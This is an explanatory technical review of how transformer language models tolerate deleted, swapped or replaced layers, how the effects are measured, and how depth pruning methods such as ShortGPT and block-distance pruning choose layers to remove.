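# How well large language models withstand changes to their internals, and how much of their depth a prediction needs

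## How a transformer builds a prediction layer by layer, and what it means for a layer to be needed

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers that have the same structure but separately learned weights. Small research models have a dozen layers, while the two models in DeepSeek's V4 series have 43 and 61 (DeepSeek, 2026). Researchers have deleted layers from trained models, swapped their positions, and added noise to what passes between them, and the predicted next token often stayed the same. To work out how much of its depth a model uses for a given prediction, one has to know what a layer contributes and what counts as a change in the prediction.

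### The residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. It then keeps one vector per token position, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with layers influencing one another only through what they add to it.

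A layer consists of two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the vector of an earlier noun. In a language model it reaches only backward in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, with two or three matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function between them. Both sublayers take as input a normalized copy of the stream. The usual normalization, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its $d$ entries and multiplies the result by learned weights $g$:

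$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Doubling the stream therefore leaves its normalized copy as it was.

The usual arrangement, called Pre-LN, normalizes what goes into a sublayer and leaves the stream itself alone. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l$$

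$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream on entry to layer $l$. The layer's update is $u_l = a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Starting from the embedding $h_0$ and substituting each line into the next gives, after $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} u_l$$

The final state $h_L$ is the embedding plus the sum of all updates. The output step normalizes $h_L$ and multiplies it by a matrix with one learned vector per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, its logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

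The sum looks as if one could strike out a term and leave the others alone. One can't, because each update depends on the stream that its layer received. If an experimenter deletes layer $s$, and a tilde marks values in the disturbed run, then

$$h_L - \tilde h_L = u_s + \sum_{l>s} (u_l - \tilde u_l)$$

The term $u_s$ is the direct loss. The sum is the total change in the later layers' outputs caused by their altered inputs, and it can add to the damage or offset part of it.

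Because normalization discards length, an update's effect depends on how far it turns the stream. An update one twentieth as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by $\arctan(1/20)$, about 3 degrees, and lengthens it by roughly 0.1%. An update of the same length pointing along the stream would not turn it. Small turns can accumulate. Forty updates, each one twentieth of the stream's starting length and all in the same direction at right angles to the starting stream, turn it by 63 degrees in total. If the updates are instead at right angles to each other as well as to the starting stream, the total is only about 18 degrees.

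Csordás and colleagues explain why late layers in particular tend to turn the stream less. At the start of training, all sublayers produce outputs of about the same length because their inputs are normalized, but the stream grows as each output is added, so later outputs are smaller relative to it. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most training runs discourage this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A small turn can still have a large effect, because the gap between two tokens' logits depends on the angle between the stream and the direction that separates the two tokens in the output matrix. A turn from 88.5 to 91.5 degrees changes which token has the higher logit.

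### Where the plain sum holds

The original transformer normalized the stream after each addition (Post-LN), which rescales everything added so far, so the stream is no longer a simple sum of the layers' outputs. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains the reason for normalizing each layer's input instead (Pre-LN). In Post-LN, the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the learning rate has to warm up slowly. Pre-LN models trained well without a warm-up. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Pre-LN as the predominant design of modern language models.

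Some variants arrange or normalize the sublayers differently but still add their outputs to the running sum. Pythia, a family of open research models, runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) notes that OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it.

Some recent large models go further. DeepSeek widened the residual stream fourfold in its V4 models and has each layer mix the four strands:

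$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $F_l$ is the layer and $A_l$, $B_l$, $C_l$ are mixing matrices that depend on the input. Kimi (2026) built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 on Attention Residuals. In that scheme, as *Depth Memory* (2026) sets it out, each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights, where Pre-LN gives every earlier output the same weight. "Skipping a layer" is ambiguous in DeepSeek's design, since one could drop the layer's output and keep the mixing, or drop both. Experiments of this kind need access to a model's internals, so almost all the published evidence comes from open-weight models, and most of those have the plain Pre-LN sum. It is unclear how far the results carry over to the newer designs, or to the strongest closed models.

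### Ways to disturb the stack

| Intervention | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|
| Deletion (bypass) | Skips layer $l$, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$ |
| Swap | Exchanges the positions of two layers; both still run |
| Replacement | Copies another layer's weights into layer $l$'s place; layer $l$'s own computation disappears |
| Ablation | Sets the output of a component (an attention head, an MLP, a neuron) to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input |
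| Activation noise | Adds a random vector to the activations at some layer |
| Weight noise | Adds random numbers to the weights, which alters the computation for every token |

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) swapped adjacent layers, running layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. Swapping keeps both layers but gives each one input unlike any it received in training. Deleting a layer also gives the layers above it unfamiliar input, and it removes the deleted layer's update. Comparing the effects of swapping and deletion gives some idea of how much the order of layers matters apart from their content.

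The measured effect of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that a model might come to rely on the average output of its layers as a constant offset. Setting a component's output to zero removes that constant as well as what the component computed about the particular text, so it can overstate how much the computation mattered. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant. Using the component's output on another input is even more realistic, but it adds information about the wrong text.

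If removing a component does heavy damage, the cause is therefore unclear. The model may have lost something it needed, or the later layers may have received an input they could not handle. Light damage is easier to interpret, because it means the model could do without that component on the texts and measure used, with the rest of the model in place.

### Yardsticks, and how they disagree

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures of capability from measures of distance. Capability measures compare the disturbed model's predictions with correct answers or actual text. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

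Distance measures compare the disturbed model with the original. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both rank the same token first. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With $p$ for the original model and $q$ for the changed one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

averaged over positions, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2. The more likely token has probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If a disturbance cuts the gap to 1, that probability falls to 0.73. The top token stays the same, yet the KL divergence is about 0.07 nats. Now suppose the gap is 0.2 and a disturbance reverses it. The first token's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats.

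Perplexity also depends on the text. In the earlier example, where the gap shrank from 2 to 1, perplexity rises from 1.44 to 1.54 if the favourite comes next 88% of the time. If it comes next 73% of the time, the original model was overconfident, and perplexity falls from 1.94 to 1.79. The damaged model is then the better predictor, although its KL divergence from the original is the same in both cases.

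Real models show the same disagreements. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals. The perturbations included layer removal and weight noise. Over a wide range of small and moderate disturbances, the share of positions where the top token changed grew roughly as the square root of KL divergence, because a small disturbance of size $\epsilon$ shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows as $\epsilon^2$. The constant of proportionality ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so at a divergence of 0.04 nats, anywhere from 3% to 11% of top tokens can change. The constant was lowest on grade-school maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

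Models that score about the same on both distance measures can still differ widely in accuracy. Felicio pruned the open model Gemma-3-4B by two methods to the same KL divergence on those maths problems, with nearly the same share of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. When Dutta and colleagues dropped more and more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, barely fell, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost linearly.

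When a disturbance changes a model's answers, the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel, because models tend to choose wrong answers by smaller margins. For Llama2-70b, the best option led the next by 0.76 on average when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. A disturbance therefore changes a larger fraction of the wrong answers, and some of these become right. Unchanged accuracy after removing layers is therefore not enough to show that the model still computes the same thing.

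### Three meanings of "needed"

A layer can be called needed in three senses. The first is that removing it does damage, which deletion experiments test. The second is that the answer cannot yet be read out of the stream before that layer. Researchers test this by applying the output step to an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens. The third is that the computation could not be done with fewer sequential steps, however wide each step was. Showing this requires a proof, or training shallower models and finding that they fail.

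The damage from deleting a layer doesn't always show how many sequential steps a prediction needs. Suppose a question requires finding the country where someone was born and then that country's capital. This takes two sequential steps, because the capital can't be looked up until the country is known. If two layers can each look up the capital, deleting either one does no harm, even though the prediction still needs that lookup. Two other layers might each add half of the evidence for an answer without using each other's output. Deleting either would do damage, even though one wider layer could do the work of both at once.

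The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B may affect the output mainly through their own updates rather than through the layers after them. Csordás and colleagues skipped the model's layers one at a time on maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half affected the output about as much as skipping an earlier one, but it hardly changed the updates of the layers that followed.

Measuring readability gives different results again. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that end just before a word such as "grandson". In every model they tested, words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. These words were the right kind of answer but not always the correct one, and the last layers still changed the probabilities.

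An answer that is unreadable at some layer may still be present there in another form. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) argues that depth can make predictive information more accessible without increasing its total amount. Within one model, the predictions for some words settle in the first layers, while others keep changing until the last. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses this difference to predict how long people take to read a word. A single figure for how much depth a model needs is therefore an average over very different cases.

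Experiments on small transformers show most directly why a task can need many layers even when a model tolerates losing some of them. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes models of several depths trained on the same synthetic data. The deeper models spread the same computation over all their layers, but the task still required a minimum depth, below which predictions would get worse. If each layer carries out a fraction of a step, removing one may do little harm even though the steps have to happen in order.

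Researchers use "effective depth" for several of these ideas. Curth and colleagues use it for the depth that a model relies on to produce an output. Wang and colleagues define effective computational depth as the sequential computation a model can use, and measure it by how much extra layers help under a controlled compute budget, so their numbers are not comparable with those of Curth and colleagues.

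### Precedents in image recognition

Layer deletion began with image classifiers. In 2016 Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie removed single layers from trained networks. Removing any one layer from VGG, which has no residual stream, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network of 110 layers, most single deletions barely changed the error, and Veit and his colleagues proposed that such networks behave like collections of many short paths. The same year, Gao Huang and colleagues found that residual image networks made fewer errors if a random set of layers was skipped at each training step and every layer was used at test time. Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin applied random layer dropping to transformers in 2019, and could then remove layers from a trained model without training it further. GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, the models in many of the later deletion experiments,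 were trained without layer dropping.

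## Deleting, swapping and replacing single layers

In their 2023 paper introducing the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues brought the deletion test from image networks to language models. They removed one layer at a time from ordinary trained transformers, and most removals did little harm. A year later, Lad and colleagues compared deleting layers with swapping adjacent ones.

### What happens when one layer goes or moves

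Lad and colleagues intervened on every layer of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which range from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12 to 48 layers. They measured each intervention's KL divergence from the original model and top-1 agreement with it, using one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large open text collection. They matched swaps with deletions. For example, a swap that ran the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5 and a deletion that ran 1-2-4-5 differed only in whether layer 3 ran. They deleted a layer by setting its whole output to zero rather than to its average, so the deletion figures may overstate how much the layer's computation mattered.

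Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, ruined every model. The predictions spread over many tokens rather than collapsing onto one. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models but mostly left the GPT-2 models' predictions unchanged. Deleting or swapping middle layers had little effect, and swaps changed less than deletions. Scores on three benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

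Lad and colleagues take the mild effect of swaps as a sign that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, but they add that this needs further experiments. The comparison with deletion shows only that a missing update usually does more harm than a misplaced one, so order could still matter a fair amount.

The abstract reports that models keep 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, but it doesn't specify which layers this range covers. It can't include the first layer, because every model fails when that layer is disturbed. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous, since the main plots show agreement with the undisturbed model. The range most plausibly describes how often the top prediction stays the same when one layer away from the ends is deleted or swapped. If so, the top prediction changes for 5–28% of tokens.

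In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, they compared the outputs of the attention and MLP steps before and after a swap. Most wrote much the same output to the residual stream as in their usual position. However, when an MLP in the earlier part of the stack ran one position early, its output was closer to that of the layer it had displaced than to its own usual output. This flexibility dropped sharply around the midpoint, and later MLPs kept writing their usual output, in directions nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. A layer can therefore tolerate a swap either because it does nearly the same job as its neighbour or because it does a different job that doesn't depend much on whether the neighbour has run yet.

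### Four proposed stages

From the deletion curves and a range of other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that models work through four stages from input to output. They looked for signs of these stages in 16 models from five families, adding Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 to the first two. They measured how various quantities change with depth. The division into stages, and the function they assign to each, are a hypothesis to explain those changes.

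Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization, in which the model assembles word fragments into words and names. Consistent with this, early attention heads concentrate on the few tokens just before the current one, and the focus widens with depth. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attends from the last piece of a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", back to its first piece, and doesn't show this pattern on random tokens. The damage from deleting the first layer is weaker evidence, because any layer would look essential in this test if removing it gave the later layers unfamiliar input. They infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and depends only on the current token, but that can't be strictly true, since the layer has attention heads.

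In the second stage, feature engineering, the middle layers are supposed to work out properties of the text that are not yet predictions. The evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, in this case to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. In the five models plotted together, the peak was below about 65%, modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. At the same depth, the logit lens still gave very spread-out predictions, so information about meaning was present before the model had narrowed down the next token.

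The narrowing begins around the midpoint, which is where Lad and colleagues place the third stage, prediction ensembling. They attribute it to what they call prediction neurons. When an MLP neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by how active it is. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix $W_U$ gives one number per vocabulary token,

$$W_U\, w_{\text{out}},$$

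which is the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit (leaving aside the final normalization). A prediction neuron has a long positive tail in these numbers, so it pushes up a small set of tokens strongly. A suppression neuron has a long negative tail and pushes a small set down. Both definitions use only the weights, so they describe what a neuron would do if active and leave open how often it is.

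Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint of the model, reach their highest density about 85% of the way through, and then give way to suppression neurons. Their density varies widely between model families. In the Phi models, prediction neurons peak at nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons at 25%, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

The evidence for "ensembling" comes from a small test. Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 of these neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This shows that the neurons carry complementary information. If several of them promote the same token, removing one layer should do little harm, which would fit the deletion results, but the probes don't test that. Self-repair, in which later components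 change what they do after an earlier one is removed, might also explain the model's tolerance.

The 2025 preprint called the last stage "residual sharpening", in which suppression neurons, by then most numerous, remove leftover features and make the prediction more decisive. MLP outputs do grow to their largest in the final layers, but the predictions don't always get sharper. In Pythia they sometimes become more spread out towards the end, as if the last layers were correcting overconfidence. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS 2025, renames the stage "residual calibration", and its abstract now offers a hypothesis instead of a framework. Both changes fit the evidence better.

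Lad and colleagues note that they average over many tokens, so their results would not reveal a class of tokens that the model processes differently. They also say they don't know why GPT-2 tolerates these changes better than Pythia. Possible reasons are that GPT-2 was trained with dropout (randomly zeroing some activations), runs attention before the MLP in each layer instead of alongside it, and has more layers at a similar size.

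### Running the middle layers out of order

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes of order than an adjacent swap. They worked mainly on Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and on BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Skipping or swapping single layers in Llama2-7B again showed that the first and last few layers are sensitive and the rest tolerant. They then changed progressively larger blocks of middle layers. In separate runs they skipped the block, reversed it, shuffled it, ran all its layers in parallel on the same input, or replaced every layer in it with a copy of the centre layer. They did not retrain Llama2-7B after any of these changes. Its score was the median over five benchmarks, scaled so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1.

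Replacing the block's layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage and soon reduced the model to chance. Skipping the block did less damage, followed by running its layers in parallel, reversing them, and putting them in random order, which did the least. It makes sense that a random order did less damage than a reversed one, because reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a shuffle leaves about half of the pairs in the right order.

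The layers therefore contribute something useful even when they run in the wrong order, and they don't all do the same thing. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that middle layers share a representation space. They also found that the residual stream points in similar directions after different middle layers, but this is weaker evidence than the reordering results, because each state is the previous one plus an update and would resemble it anyway.

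Averaging the parallel layers' outputs and feeding the result back into them, for three passes in all, did the least damage of any variant. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after another layer has prepared their input. Another possible explanation is the averaging itself. If each layer's output includes the stream it received, averaging $M$ outputs adds only $1/M$ of the summed updates, so it would take about $M$ passes to add the full amount.

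Repeating layers in their normal order doesn't seem to improve a frozen model. Lad and colleagues repeated layers starting from different depths and tracked the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. Entropy alone can't show whether repetition helps, because a model may become more confident without being right more often. When Sun and colleagues repeated layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, its benchmark scores stayed below those of the unmodified model.

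Nearly every change hurt performance most on maths word problems and science questions. In one example, Llama2-7B with some of its layers run in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly and then computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning depends on the order of layers within a single pass. They may be right, but the same rate of small errors would also do more damage on the maths problems. A word problem requires a long written answer in which one wrong digit spoils the result, while on several of the other benchmarks the model only has to pick an option.

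When Sun and colleagues plotted the effect of skipping layers against the share of layers skipped, the curves were similar for Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Swaps test order, replacements test sameness

The failure of the copied centre layer suggests that two layers can be easy to swap and still be poor substitutes for each other. A short calculation shows why. Let $g_i(x)$ be the update that layer $i$ adds when the stream is $x$, and let $J_i$ be the matrix that turns a small change in $x$ into the resulting change in that update. Suppose that layer $j$ follows directly after layer $i$. To first order, the three interventions change the stream after both layers by

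$$\text{swap:}\quad J_i g_j - J_j g_i$$

$$\text{replacing } i \text{ with } j\text{:}\quad (g_j - g_i) + J_j (g_j - g_i)$$

$$\text{deleting } i\text{:}\quad -g_i - J_j g_i$$

Swapping two layers is harmless if neither layer's update depends much on the other's, even if the updates are very different, whereas replacing one layer with the other is harmless only if their updates are similar. If the updates have the same length and are at right angles, the main term of the error from replacement is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as that from deletion, so replacing the layer is worse than deleting it.

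The gap between deleting layers and replacing them with copies of the centre layer widens as more layers are changed. Suppose nine layers make updates of equal length, all at right angles to one another. Ignoring how the layers respond to each other, deleting all nine shifts the stream by three update lengths. Running the centre layer nine times instead shifts it by about eight and a half, because the repeated updates all point in the same direction. Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama2-7B, where the copies made successive states drift apart.

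Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, ran both tests on the same models. The swap score for a pair of layers is the KL divergence between the original model and the model with the two layers exchanged. The replacement score is the larger of the two divergences obtained by copying each layer into the other's place in turn. In GPT-2 Medium the two scores agree. Its most similar pair, layers 4 and 5, scores about 0.036 nats on both tests, and 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs have a replacement score below 0.10. The exception is the first pair, which scores 2.60.

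Swap and replacement scores diverge in Qwen3-8B. Of the 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart, 18 have a swap score below 0.10, but none has a replacement score that low. Layers 25 and 26, for example, score 0.056 for a swap and 0.334 for a replacement.

Garcia then used each score to choose which layers to delete. The table shows how much perplexity increased on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and includes one arbitrary choice of layers for comparison.

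| Model | Layers deleted | Chosen by swap score | Chosen by replacement score | Arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 45.4% | 116.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 85.0% | 84.7% | 142.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, removing the three layers chosen by the replacement score degrades the model nearly five times as much as removing the three chosen by the swap score, and more than removing an arbitrary three. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from how Garcia applied the swap score. Its figures for three and five layers come from a variant that chooses only from layers 15 to 21. With a variant that spreads out its choices, removing three layers degrades the model by 15.3%, not far below the arbitrary set's 17.2%.

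On Llama-3.1-8B, deletions based on the swap and replacement scores tie in the damage they do, though they remove different layers. With three deletions, using the swap score removes layers 24 to 26 and using the replacement score removes layers 9 to 11. Neither set does better than the arbitrary one. The swap scores are lower than the replacement scores for every neighbouring pair in this model too, but most replacement scores are also small, so either score leads to tolerable choices. Garcia groups Mistral-7B with Llama, but the Mistral comparison uses the swap-based choices in both columns, so the result had to be a tie.

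On a smaller sample, Garcia also checked how well each score ranks pairs by the damage that deletion actually does, and the result complicates the advice to trust swaps. In Qwen3-8B the rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.78 for replacement and 0.62 for swaps. The replacement score was therefore the better guide to pairs in general, even though the first few layers it ranked as safest to delete were bad choices. Both scores measure deletion damage only indirectly, and with so few models tested it is hard to say in advance which will fail. SLEB, which deletes a layer, measures the damage and then chooses again, did clearly better than both on Llama when three or more layers were deleted.

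The gap between the scores develops during training. In Pythia-1.4B, replacement scores exceeded swap scores by an average of 0.034 nats at random initialization and 0.403 at the end of training, though the gap didn't grow steadily. The median at the end was only 0.067, so a few specialized layers account for most of the average. Rotary position encoding, a common way to give attention information about token positions, doesn't appear to cause the gap. Garcia found similar gaps in small models trained with and without it, and switching it off in Qwen3-8B didn't remove the gap.

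### Following a deletion through training

If layers specialize during training, deleting layers from a finished model shows only the end of that process. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, deleted single layers, other than the first and last, at several points in the training of OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia models. For each layer, they counted how often the deletion changed the top token over 4,608 predictions. The intact model and the model missing a layer always read the same original text.

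The ranking of layers from least to most sensitive was fairly stable. The median rank correlation was 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 between the first and last, which were taken at about 10% and 100% of the training stage. The lowest individual correlation between the first and last was 0.38. The amount of damage changed more than the ranking did. A fifth of the layers typically accounted for about two-thirds of the total change between the first and last checkpoints, and these were largely the same layers whether the text was encyclopedic, mathematical or code. An early checkpoint can therefore roughly indicate which layers will matter, but it is a poor guide to how much they will matter.

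Average disagreement rose during training in four of the five models, which means they became less tolerant. It fell slightly in the fifth, OLMo-2 7B, from 14.6% to 13.1% on general text. In Pythia-160M, for which Tao and colleagues had six separate training runs, it rose from 29% to 37%. The rise also appeared among predictions that the intact model made with equal confidence, so a growing number of near-ties can't explain it.

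Deleting a layer might do more damage late in training because the missing update is larger, or because the layers above have become more sensitive to its absence. To separate these explanations, Tao and colleagues measured the missing update relative to the stream, then shrank it to a common relative size at the early and late checkpoints and measured how far the output distribution moved. In Pythia-160M, the missing update grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the stream. At matched size, averaged over four strengths, the output moved about 9% less at the late checkpoint. So the damage grew because the layers' updates became larger. The rest of the network became slightly less sensitive on average, though slightly more sensitive to the weakest disturbances.

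In OLMo-2 7B, the missing update stayed at 39% of the stream, but the output changed only about a quarter as much as in Pythia-160M under a disturbance of similar relative size. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the gap can't be attributed to scale alone.

Tao and colleagues tested whether later layers make up for the particular layer that is missing. They compared the gap left by the missing update with two substitutes of the same size, a random direction and a missing update taken from another position in the text. If later layers compensate for the specific loss, the real gap should shrink more than either substitute on its way to the output. In the final Pythia checkpoint, it shrank slightly more than the random gaps but slightly less than those taken from other positions, which failed the criterion they had registered beforehand. They ran this comparison on only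 three layers in each model, so it doesn't rule out self-repair, but in these models the tolerance looks more like a general damping of disturbances than a response to a particular loss.

### How intact is "largely intact"?

At the end of training, deleting one interior layer changes the top token at about one in eight positions in OLMo-2 7B and 27% of positions in OLMo-2 1B, both measured on WikiText-2. In Pythia-160M, the figure is 44% on WikiText-2 and 37% on text from a commonsense benchmark. These averages exclude the first layer, which would raise them. One layer is a larger part of a smaller model: a twelfth of Pythia-160M, a sixteenth of OLMo-2 1B and a thirty-second of OLMo-2 7B. OLMo-2 7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-2 1B, and its top token changes about half as often, as one would expect if each layer contributed a smaller share of the computation.

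All three models hold up well compared with a model missing its first layer, which produces almost nothing usable. But if each token had an independent 13% chance of changing, or about one in eight, a 20-token continuation would match the original only about 6% of the time. This estimate is crude, because changes cluster where the model gave several tokens similar probabilities, and many changes only swap one acceptable word for another. Even so, an altered model can keep its general competence and still rarely produce the same paragraph as the original.

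KL thresholds raise the same problem. Garcia calls two layers strongly similar when the KL score is below 0.05 nats. If Felicio's relation between KL divergence and changed tokens holds here, a disturbance of 0.05 nats changes between 3% and 13% of top tokens, depending on the model and the text. The upper end matches the effect of deleting an average layer of OLMo-2 7B.

Task scores can diverge just as widely after a single deletion. When Garcia removed layer 17 from Qwen3-8B, the least damaging of the single deletions tested, perplexity rose by only 2.5%. The model kept about 96% of its score on two multiple-choice benchmarks but 75% on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the exact last word of a passage.

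## Removing many layers at once, and which abilities are lost

A model usually still works without one of its interior layers, so engineers try deleting many layers permanently to reduce the compute needed to run it, which is called depth pruning. The total harm isn't the sum of the harm from each deletion alone, because each deletion changes the input to the layers after it. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 layers from a 32-layer model. Most pruning methods therefore rank layers by a score that is quick to compute, delete the lowest-ranked ones and sometimes train the shortened model to restore lost performance.

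### Scores for choosing the layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by how far it turns the residual stream. They run unlabelled text through the model and compare the stream before and after layer $i$ at every position $t$. The layer's Block Influence is one minus the average cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{h_{i,t} \cdot h_{i+1,t}}{\lVert h_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert h_{i+1,t}\rVert}\right]$$

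ShortGPT scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. A layer that leaves the direction unchanged scores 0, and one that turns it by 3 degrees scores about 0.0014. ShortGPT then deletes the lowest-scoring layers all at once, without further training. The score doesn't measure whether later layers respond to the turn, and it is calculated for each layer with all the others in place.

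Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, score a whole block of $n$ consecutive layers instead. They measure the angle between the stream on entry to layer $\ell$ and on entry to layer $\ell+n$:

$$d(\ell, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{\ell,T} \cdot h_{\ell+n,T}}{\lVert h_{\ell,T}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n,T}\rVert}\right)$$

The block distance measures the angle between the vectors entering and leaving a block of layers, scaled so that identical directions give 0 and a right angle gives 0.5. It is averaged over many texts, using only the last token $T$ of each, because that token's vector is the only one that can depend on the whole text. Block Influence instead scores each layer separately, so it can't show how the changes combine. If ten layers each turn the vector by 3 degrees, the total turn can be 30 degrees or only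 about 9, depending on whether the turns are in the same direction. The ten layers get the same Block Influence scores in both cases, but the block distance differs.

Men and colleagues used a simple measure, Block Influence, to choose 10 of the 40 layers of Llama2-13B to remove. The model's average score over 13 benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5, or 92% of the original. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 55.0 to either 52.2 (in the paper's introduction) or 54.7 (in its results table).

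The averages hide near-total failures on some tests. Llama2-7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score after losing 27% of its parameters (44.0, down from 45.4), but its score on XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The XSum score of Baichuan2-7B, a mainly Chinese model, fell from 20.8 to 0.04. The 13-billion-parameter versions of both models kept most of their summarizing ability. The averages also include tests that couldn't reveal a lost ability because the intact model was already guessing. For example, the intact Llama2-7B scored 33% on a language-inference test with three possible answers.

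### Cutting out a block and healing the join

Gromov and colleagues follow a short procedure:

1. Choose how many layers, $n$, to remove.
2. Run sample text through the intact model and compute $d(\ell, n)$ for every possible starting layer $\ell$.
3. Find the starting layer $\ell^*$ with the smallest distance.
4. Delete layers $\ell^*$ to $\ell^*+n-1$ and feed the stream straight into layer $\ell^*+n$.
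5. If necessary, heal the model with a short training run.

They heal each model with QLoRA, a low-memory form of fine-tuning that stores the model's weights at 4-bit precision, keeps them fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. The healing uses 164 or 328 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. That is less than 0.02% of the about 2 trillion tokens Llama 2 was originally trained on, so healing can't have retaught the model much of its knowledge.

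They applied this to seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing let them remove slightly more layers before the drop. Men and colleagues also saw MMLU accuracy fall sharply at one particular layer as they pruned Llama-2 further.

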